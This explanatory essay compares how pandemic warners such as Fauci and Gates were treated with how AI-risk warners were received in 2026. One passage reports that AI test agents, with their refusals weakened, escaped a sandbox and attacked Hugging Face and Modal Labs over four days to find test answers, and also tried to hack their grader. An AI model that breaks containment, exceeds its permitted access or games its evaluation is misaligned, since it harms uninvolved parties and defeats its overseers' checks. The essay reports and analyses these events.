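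Fauci's lawyer, David Schertler, called the vote "a crude political stunt" to punish his client for exercising his constitutional rights. Gary Peters, the committee's leading Democrat, objected that criminal contempt punishes a witness without making him talk, so the committee would learn nothing. He said future witnesses would also use the precedent to resist the committee. Richard Blumenthal said Fauci's lawyer was treated worse than lawyers at the McCarthy hearings of 1954, who could at least speak. Ron Johnson, a Republican, replied that after six years the country had still had no reckoning over the pandemic, and promised more investigations.

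Paul also took an unusual route to the prosecutors. Normally the full Senate votes on contempt, as it did unanimously in 2024 in the case of Ralph de la Torre, the head of a bankrupt hospital company. CBS News' *Senate votes to hold Steward Health Care CEO Ralph de la Torre* notes that this was the Senate's first criminal contempt finding since 1971. In Fauci's case, a full Senate resolution would have needed 60 votes, which the Republicans did not have.

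The contempt law allows a committee to file its statement with the president of the Senate, Vice-President JD Vance, when Congress is not in session. Paul first referred the matter directly to the Justice Department, saying he did not want to "waste time", and delivered nothing to Vance until 25 August, according to ABC Money. Bypassing Vance at first could matter in court, because in 1966 a federal appeals court overturned contempt convictions on the grounds that the Speaker of the House had certified the cases during a recess without considering whether he should.

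Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, went to prison under Biden for contempt of Congress, so the threat to Fauci is real. But they had defied their subpoenas altogether, whereas Fauci attended and claimed a constitutional privilege. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, can either decide whether to charge him or leave that decision to a grand jury, according to The New York Sun's *Fauci Contempt Referral Easier Said Than Done*.

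No decision had become public by late November. Edwards, in *Jeanine Pirro quietly revives grand jury hunt to unmask Supreme Court leaker*, summarises a *New York Times* report that grand jurors and judges in Washington have repeatedly blocked cases that seemed to follow Trump's wishes. Some senior officials now think politically sensitive charges may be impossible there until he leaves office. The report concerned a different investigation and did not mention Fauci, but Pirro would probably face the same grand juries and judges if she charged him.

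### State and federal investigations

Hours after the hearing, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation into whether Fauci had broken state law. Alabama and Louisiana soon joined, according to Raw Story's *MAGA revenge campaign against Fauci heats up as red states file subpoenas* (2026), based on Politico's reporting. Biden's pardon does not protect Fauci from state charges, but the states would have to find a state crime committed by a federal official who worked mostly in Maryland and Washington and had no power to close anything in Florida. The investigation also strengthens his claim that answering Paul's questions was risky.

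The federal investigation extends beyond Fauci. On 5 September *The New York Times* reported that the FBI and prosecutors had gathered evidence on at least eight scientists. The South Korean broadcaster SBS summarises the report in *FBI '코로나 기원' 수사 확대…파우치·노벨상 수상자도 대상*. Under Biden, the FBI had mainly asked whether the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory. Under Trump, investigators began to ask whether scientists had helped play down that possibility, and demanded phone records, emails and details of grants and payments. Prosecutors in the Morens case also asked for any emails Fauci had sent to certain researchers from a personal account.

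One of the eight is Richard Roberts, a 1993 Nobel laureate who organised a letter in 2020 condemning the cancellation of EcoHealth's grant. Fauci's lawyer denied any wrongdoing and said there were no grounds for an investigation, according to *Ameriško pravosodje preiskuje Faučija in najmanj sedem drugih znanstvenikov* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. It is unclear what the investigators have found.

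Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina who had spent decades warning about coronaviruses, lost his post without being charged with a crime. Haslam's *11 Seconds of UNC Silence* quotes a *New York Times* account of the case. Kennedy's health department removed Baric from his federal grants, and the university put him on leave. The university reinstated him in January 2026, but in May the department suspended him from federal contracts and proposed to bar him from future grants. Days later the university announced his retirement. Kennedy claimed on Fox News that Fauci had paid Baric to develop techniques for "weaponizing" COVID-19. The *Times* noted that nobody has offered clear evidence that Baric's work helped to start the pandemic.

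Some of the officials now pursuing Fauci had quarrelled with him earlier. Jay Bhattacharya, now director of NIH, co-wrote a declaration in October 2020 that opposed lockdowns for most people. Collins, who led NIH at the time, emailed Fauci that the declaration needed a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal, which Bhattacharya had reason to resent. On the day of the Senate hearing, when Bhattacharya was also acting director of the CDC, he accused Fauci of having "abused the place of power" (CBS News, *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"*).

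In a letter on 18 November, Bhattacharya asked *Nature* to investigate whether Fauci, Collins and Jeremy Farrar had secretly helped to write the "Proximal Origin" paper, and suggested that it might need retracting. Kristian Andersen, the lead author, answered that there had been no ghostwriting. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to Fauci, calls the letter part of a long personal battle. Whatever Bhattacharya's motive, a journal can check who wrote a paper from drafts and emails.

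### Gates and Jeffrey Epstein

Gates has faced no comparable legal campaign over the pandemic. Much of the recent damage to his reputation has come from his meetings with Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. Gates began meeting him in 2011 and has said that they discussed raising money for global health. Epstein died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. *The New York Times* reported the meetings that October, and they drew attention again when Gates and his wife announced their divorce in May 2021. That August, Gates told CNN that spending time with Epstein had been a huge mistake.

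The first stories about Gates and Epstein came out before COVID-19, so some of the people who distrusted Gates in 2020 may have had Epstein in mind as well as vaccines. But the microchip rumor did not depend on Epstein. The early coverage also did not destroy Gates's standing, since he was still second in YouGov's ranking of admired men in 2021.

Coverage intensified sharply after Congress ordered the Justice Department to release its files on Epstein in November 2025. House Democrats published photographs of Gates from Epstein's estate in December, and the department released more than three million pages on 30 January 2026. These included notes from 2013 in which Epstein made allegations about Gates's private life. Gates's spokesperson called the allegations absurd and completely false. Gates said he regretted every minute he had spent with Epstein. He testified to the House in June 2026.

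An allegation in Epstein's private notes is weak evidence, because he was a practised liar who may have wanted something to use against Gates. But the meetings between the two men are not in dispute, and they give people of any party a reason to question Gates's judgement and integrity that has nothing to do with viruses. To measure how much trust Gates lost because of the files, we would need polls that asked the same question before and after January 2026 and reported results by party. The YouGov ranking can't show this because it seems to have ended in 2021.

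Invitations are a rough measure of Gates's influence. In September 2025, after five years of theories about microchips and planned pandemics, he sat next to Melania Trump at a White House dinner for technology executives. In February 2026, three weeks after the large release of Epstein files, he withdrew from a keynote speech at an AI summit in Delhi hours before he was due to give it. His foundation said he wanted the focus to stay on the summit. Given the timing, Epstein is a much more likely reason for the withdrawal than the pandemic.

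### What influence each man kept

Gates has kept his money, and with it much of his influence abroad. In May 2025 he promised that his foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and then close. Its budget for 2026, about $9 billion, is its largest ever. When the United States left the WHO in January 2026, the organisation became more dependent on its remaining donors, including the foundation. The WHO had also adopted part of what Gates asked for in 2015 when it set up a Global Health Emergency Corps in 2023 to coordinate national teams of experts, though this is much less than the standing force he had described.

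Gates met Trump several times in 2025 and argued for vaccines and foreign aid, but he has had little success in changing American policy. That June, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries and that Gates's foundation had helped to create. The foundation pledged $1.6 billion to Gavi that week, but it could not replace the American government's money. Trump had also cut aid programmes that had nothing to do with Gates, so the Gavi decision is poor evidence that hostility to Gates changed the policy.

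Fauci had no fortune to rely on, and he lost most of his power when he retired at the end of 2022. He chose to retire, at 82, so the backlash did not cause this loss. Georgetown University made him a professor in 2023, and his memoir, *On Call*, became a bestseller in 2024. Half of Americans still had confidence in him in August 2026. Osterholm never held as powerful an office, and he still advises medical associations and the public on vaccines.

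Fauci's 2017 request for a standing emergency fund had partly succeeded before COVID-19. In 2018 Congress created a reserve fund for outbreaks at the CDC, and the government drew on it in early 2020. The fund started with $50 million, a small fraction of what Obama had requested for Zika alone.

Fauci now has almost no influence on the federal government. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page that promoted the lab-leak theory and attacked him by name. Early in 2026 *Nature* reported that managers at his old institute had told staff to remove the words "pandemic preparedness" from its website.

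## How people who warn about AI are received

Gates still had an audience, and in August 2026 he used it to warn about artificial intelligence. He joined many other AI warners, people who say publicly that advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm and that preparation is inadequate. Some are academics, some run or work for AI companies, and some are critics outside both universities and the industry. They disagree about how severe the harm could be and what to do about it, and their opponents accuse them of different things.

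### Who is warning

The best-known academics who warn about AI are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and in December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Bengio chairs an international scientific review of AI safety. Expertise alone does not settle the question, since LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated.

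In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, was among them.

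Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university post, is the most prominent of the outside critics. He has written for more than twenty years about the danger of machines much cleverer than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development.

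Open warnings from inside AI companies used to be rare. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their companies over risk, The Hill reported. Six of them withheld their names. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies put their names to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The leading signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

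The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, told readers that they had.

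The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents ignored this distinction too. He thought so many people could sign because the letter was cautiously worded. The signatories held a range of views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

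Amodei went further that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
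- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He still thought that the earlier open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, had made little sense. The models of that time were so weak, he wrote, that studying their safety was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Supporters of a pause could answer that governments might have used the three years after the letter to build the tools that Amodei and his fellow signatories now say are missing.

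### The break-in at Hugging Face

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of an incident two months earlier at Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers around the world.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have made their hacking skill hard to measure. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet.

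According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in software that stores copies of downloads. They used it to gain wider permissions until they reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that the agents used a chain of login credentials to attack Hugging Face and the company Modal Labs over four days before people detected and stopped them.

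OpenAI described the agents as looking for answers. Amodei wrote that they had acted as a swarm and had also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. On either account, the agents attacked companies unrelated to their task in order to do better on a test.

### Which warnings it bears out

Amodei had described this kind of failure ten years earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with five others. The paper discussed "reward hacking", where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and harmful side effects on things the designers forgot to mention. Two of his co-authors, Chris Olah and John Schulman, also signed the 2026 letter. The break-in fits both descriptions closely. But the paper was a general warning based on known cases, since researchers had already seen small systems cheat at games and it named no company or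 date.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came closer to the event. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised its first category of risk as AI "autonomy", meaning systems that might be reckless, unstable or deceptive. Six months later, a swarm of agents had acted recklessly. The public evidence from the break-in is less informative about whether they would deceive the people in charge of them, so it supports only part of the warning.

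The break-in is also relevant to an argument between Amodei and the outside critics. In January he had objected that their theory rests on a hidden assumption, that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that this was a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. Another had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaint that Amodei had misrepresented him. By September Amodei was writing that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". That sounds much closer to his critics' theory, though single-mindedness during one test does not show that a model has a lasting goal.

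In 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Gates all signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The break-in at Hugging Face does not show that AI will kill everyone. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei himself called the economic damage minimal. The incident cannot refute Yudkowsky's forecast either, because that forecast concerns machines far more capable than these agents. It also provides no evidence about unemployment or biological weapons.

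Some past caution looks excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research director, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Amodei's newest forecast is bolder. He fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

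| Warning | Forecast | How it stands after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Systems will reach high scores by unintended and harmful means | Well supported |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | People may misuse a text generator on a large scale | OpenAI found little misuse that year, and the break-in is unrelated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superintelligence will kill everyone | Untested |
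| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may act recklessly, unstably or deceptively | Supported on recklessness |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents may be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months | Open until March to September 2027 |

OpenAI had given the models a hacking test and weakened their refusals, so the break-in is poor evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. A sceptic can fairly blame a badly built sandbox. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The two explanations are compatible, since good containment matters most when a system will try to escape.

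### Endorsements, and Trump's answer

Rival executives supported Amodei within hours. Altman agreed that frontier AI development should be paced and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

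Politicians had heard the argument before September. On 29 July, the day after the employees' letter, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI.

On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Chitwood reported that the post belittled Amodei (*Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). Scribner counted it as Trump's third such response in three days (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Trump said that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The two had already quarrelled in February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

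Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes other posts from those days, in which Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. He also called the warnings a "hoax", as TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports. Two of his arguments deserve an answer. He said that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that a slowdown would help China catch up. Amodei takes the second argument seriously enough to want tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

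China's state-run *Global Times* reached the opposite conclusion from Trump. It called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Two weeks later Trump signed an agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into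 laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The accord partly delivered Amodei's first and second steps. An outside auditor can be much less intrusive than an evaluator who works in the building. The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards, as he had wanted, but none of their promises limits the speed of progress. Still, Trump had moved somewhat away from the view that a clever president is enough protection.

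In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He again called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, who thinks Amodei wants too little control over AI, responded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Anthropic was itself racing towards superintelligence, which leads others to race, and that even its best safety practice was "woefully inadequate". Trump thinks Amodei wants too much control over AI.

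### Marketing, regulatory capture and cults

Three accusations recur against people who warn about AI. Those who run AI companies are accused of advertising, or of wanting rules that would hurt their competitors. The accusation of belonging to a cult is usually made against outside critics such as Yudkowsky and the movement around them.

In August 2026, a columnist at PJ Media, a conservative site, accused AI companies of using warnings as advertising. The companies "tend to overplay how dangerous their models are" because danger implies power, the columnist wrote, giving GPT-2 as an example. Quartz had made a milder version of the point in January, calling Amodei's essay a "positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. Others suspected the September essay was a ploy ahead of a public share sale, since Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the American stock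 market regulator.

A warning can work as publicity, whatever its author intends. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened its report on Amodei's January essay by introducing him as "the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business". But the essay also proposed remedies, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these were a better reason to read it than its warnings.

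The companies' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their writing is. In his September essay, Amodei told investors about dangerous incidents at his own company, Anthropic, and invited outsiders in to look for more. Altman said that OpenAI would wait until 2027 to sell shares while it concentrated on safety. Both moves could hurt the companies, which counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. But a company can have several reasons for delaying a share sale, and outside evaluators may do Anthropic little harm if they find nothing bad.

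Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that the companies ask for rules because the rules would protect them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that month that the company had backed a California safety law which exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Vice-President JD Vance was more tentative in September 2026, when he said it was odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

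Vance's suspicion makes some economic sense, because limits on the pace of progress would tend to preserve the lead that Anthropic and OpenAI held. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Willison describes an open letter published that July in defense of open-weights models, which anyone can download and adapt. Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later denied that it had ever advocated banning such models. None of this proves bad faith. Amodei was writing about AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the concern to protect the company. But a sincere person can still prefer remedies that suit his company, which is a good reason to have outsiders write the rules.

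In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "'AI risk' has developed into a cult", which is the best-known accusation of this kind. He compared its followers to earlier groups that expected the end of the world. His firm invests in AI companies, so he too has a financial interest in the argument.

Some AI warners accept part of the criticism. Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, that any group of believers drifts towards becoming one unless it constantly resists. In his January essay, Amodei criticised people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". The accusation fits some warners much better than others. Hinton spent decades in mainstream research, and the signatories of the 2026 letter earn their living by building AI. A group can behave like a cult and still be right about a danger, so the accusation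 does not refute the argument.

### What Republicans and Democrats think

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI much less than you might expect from how their politicians talk. The Pew Research Center regularly asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021 Republicans were more concerned than Democrats, but by 2025 the two groups were equally concerned.

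In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The later figures in the table come second-hand from PJ Media, which gives no sample sizes.

| Pollster and date | Question or answer | Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | More concerned than excited | 10,260 | 45% | 31% |
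| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 5,023 | 50% | 51% |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 3,128 | 79% | 88% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Oppose an AI data centre in the local area | – | 63% | 75% |
| YouGov, 2026 | AI will reduce the number of jobs in the US | – | 56% | 74% |

Concern about AI has kept growing. In Pew's polling, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited by August 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only 9 per cent were more excited. YouGov found that 45 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and that three-quarters wanted more regulation, with support nearly as high among Republicans as among Democrats. Pew's question does not distinguish people who fear extinction from those who worry about electricity bills or a child's homework.

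Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom to trust. In 2025 Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Trump was in office, so both groups may have been judging his government in general as much as its ability to regulate AI.

These polls all predate Trump's mid-September posts, so they cannot show whether his supporters followed him. No national poll seems to have reported, by party, whether people trust Amodei, Hinton, Bengio or Yudkowsky. Support for regulation is a poor guide to how the public sees the people who ask for it, because many Americans may want strict rules on AI and also distrust an AI company's chief executive who calls for them.

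### Threats and claims of staging

There are few public reports of people being threatened for warning about AI. Some threats may have gone unreported, and nobody appears to have surveyed people who warn about AI the way *Nature* surveyed COVID-19 scientists. Most of the known violence has come from people who fear AI and blame those who build it. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an apparent threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Altman has warned about AI himself, but the suspect seems to have been angry at him for developing it.

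Claims that OpenAI staged the Hugging Face break-in are also hard to find in published sources. People have been more suspicious of the warnings that followed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before Amodei's September essay with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Alberto mentioned the possibility of an "orchestrated campaign" but thought it made no difference to the argument. Careless reporting of the break-in could encourage such theories. Outlook India described it as the work of an agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and The Indian Express called it an experiment by the two companies, although Hugging Face was the victim.

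The columnist at PJ Media instead suggested that Chinese propaganda had turned Americans against AI. The evidence was an announcement by the social network X that it had found a farm of about 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which had posted in a way that could manipulate a debate. Those 200 accounts can hardly explain why half the country is worried about AI, especially since concern had been rising for years.

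### Gates's warning about AI

Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website on 26 August 2026 and gave interviews about it to several news organisations. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he named three dangers: harm to children's development, more capable criminals, and the loss of jobs for young people. He told Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that AI had a very high chance of doing more harm than good "on the current course and speed".

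Gates explained his motives at greatest length in an hour-long interview with *The New York Times*, which an Indian newspaper reprinted as *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates* (Weise). He said that recent progress had far exceeded his expectations. Anthropic's programming tool had shocked him because it was now, in a meaningful sense, better than he was at programming, the subject he knows best. He also said the industry had ignored milestones it had once promised to treat as reasons for caution. His remedies included new taxes and bans.

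Gates accused technology executives of hiding their fears. He said they were very worried in private but warned one another that honesty would endanger "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". His accusation is the opposite of the claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, though both could be true of different companies, or of the same company addressing different audiences. Gates named nobody, so readers have to take his word for what he was told. By then, more than a thousand employees had put their worries in writing.

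The columnist at PJ Media argued that Gates was warning about AI to repair his reputation. Gates had once been the most admired man in the world, the columnist wrote, but his divorce, his foundation's part in the pandemic and his meetings with Epstein had made him a "public pariah". The columnist thought AI was a good subject for a comeback because it was unpopular with both parties, called the essay and the interviews "100% a deliberate rollout", and predicted that more would follow.

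The columnist is surely right that Gates sought publicity, since he spoke to several news organisations about his 6,000-word essay. The timing also fits, as Weise noted that Gates was emerging from a long period of scandal and seemed readier to appear in public after testifying to the House in June. But authors who aren't recovering from a scandal arrange interviews in the same way. The columnist also claimed that Gates had avoided public attention for over a year, although he had sat beside Melania Trump at a White House dinner the previous September.

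Gates also took up the subject before he needed it to help his reputation. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, before the largest release of Epstein files, though he remained mostly optimistic about AI until 2026. The column offers no evidence that he doubts what he wrote, and he could believe the warning while also hoping that it improves his reputation. Gates told Weise that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and his past as an aggressive head of Microsoft, which a court found in 2000 to have abused its monopoly.

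Other critics focused more on Gates's proposals than on his motives. ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026) featured an expert who doubted his solutions.

Gates kept up the campaign in September while trying to keep talking with Trump. He had discussed his concerns with Trump and his team and planned to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, later in the year, according to Newsit's *Μπιλ Γκέιτς*, a Greek account of a Reuters interview. When reporters asked about Trump's view of AI, Gates said, "Most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving," according to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*.

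Gates's foundation also announced that month that it would spend at least $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI in health, education and farming, mainly to benefit poorer people. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks AI could do great good if governments manage it well. But he is now warning about AI while paying to spread it, and he has more money to spend on it than almost anyone else who warns about it.

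## Whether AI warners face the same reversal

Gates has warned about both pandemics and AI. Critics have questioned his motives and remedies on AI, but few people seem to think he is planning an AI disaster. His pandemic talk also drew little hostility at first. The accusations that he had planned a pandemic came five years later, after COVID-19 began. AI has had no comparable event. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and didn't change most people's lives. The best comparison for the reception of AI warners in 2026 is therefore the reception of Gates and Fauci in 2019, and any claim about a reversal is a forecast.

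### COVID-19 as a precedent

Writers on AI strategy began drawing lessons from the pandemic while it was still spreading. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared COVID-19 to a "slow takeoff", in which AI gains dangerous abilities gradually enough for people to react. She argued that governments had the same kind of chance with COVID-19, but largely failed to learn from SARS, act on the signs in February 2020 or agree early that there was a serious problem.

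Some readers thought the comparison too gloomy because the pandemic raised problems that nobody had faced for generations, such as broken supply chains, while the causes of AI misbehaviour might stay much the same as systems grow more powerful. Another reader found it strange to expect fewer surprises from an unprecedented technology than from a virus. A later essay, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, uses the whole pandemic as evidence because earlier writers had judged the response in the middle of the crisis.

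Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that if governments would not stop risky gain-of-function research even after a pandemic, they would not control AI after a smaller AI disaster. One reader replied that a shock might still lead the main AI companies to slow down without any change in policy. The events of 2026 fit that reply fairly well so far, since Amodei changed his mind because of the break-in before it led to any new law.

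Others doubt that people would agree on what had happened. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation, because someone else can call the same event a minor bug that is easy to fix. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the comment in which Gwern made this argument.

Most of this debate is about whether society would act, and little is about what would happen to the people who predicted the disaster. Yudkowsky came closest to the second question when he called it a gloomy fact that, after the pandemic, about half of the United States no longer wanted vaccines. He exaggerated, since about four in five Americans had at least one dose, and he assumed that the virus was synthetic, which is still disputed. But he was right that a disaster can turn people against the remedy.

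### Foreknowledge and control

The first step of the pandemic accusation is easy to repeat with AI. Gates gave one famous talk, while Yudkowsky has written essays for more than twenty years and Amodei has made a forecast that gives a date. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published in September 2026, Dragu (2026) asked readers of The New American, a John Birch Society magazine, whether more than a decade of such warnings was an excuse for global control. People asked the same about Gates and the World Health Organization.

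The likeness is weaker at the next step, because AI companies already build the technology said to be dangerous, whereas accusers had to invent a way for Gates to make a virus. Critics can therefore suspect the companies without alleging a plot. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of destruction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* accuses OpenAI of using the break-in to hint that the frightening future has already arrived.

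Warnings about AI also differ from pandemic warnings as evidence. Someone secretly planning a pandemic would have good reason to keep quiet, but someone hoping to profit from fear of AI has to speak. Suppose a sincerely worried executive has a 90 per cent chance of warning the public, and an unworried one who wants publicity has a 60 per cent chance. Both figures are guesses. A listener who thought the two equally likely before hearing the warning should afterwards put the chance of a publicity stunt at 40 per cent (0.6 ÷ 1.5). That is only ten percentage points lower than before, so a person can remain suspicious without making the mistakes that led people to treat Gates's talk as evidence of mass murder.

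AI warners also lack the pandemic warners' best defence, the historical record. Anyone could look up past pandemics and see why Fauci expected an outbreak, but no comparable record exists for extinction caused by AI. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. He is questioning the warners' competence. An AI accident could partly restore confidence in their competence, but it would do much less to convince people that they are honest.

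### Builders and donors

The Gates Foundation only owned shares in vaccine companies, whereas Amodei and Altman run companies that build the AI they warn about. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) reports that Altman warned energy utilities of an AI attack on the power grid while trying to sell them OpenAI's products. Suspicion of a commercial motive in that case has some factual basis.

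Other evidence is harder to interpret. According to the Los Angeles Times, reporters obtained a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic told possible investors that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors may sue over one that was left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, although a critic could call it advertising.

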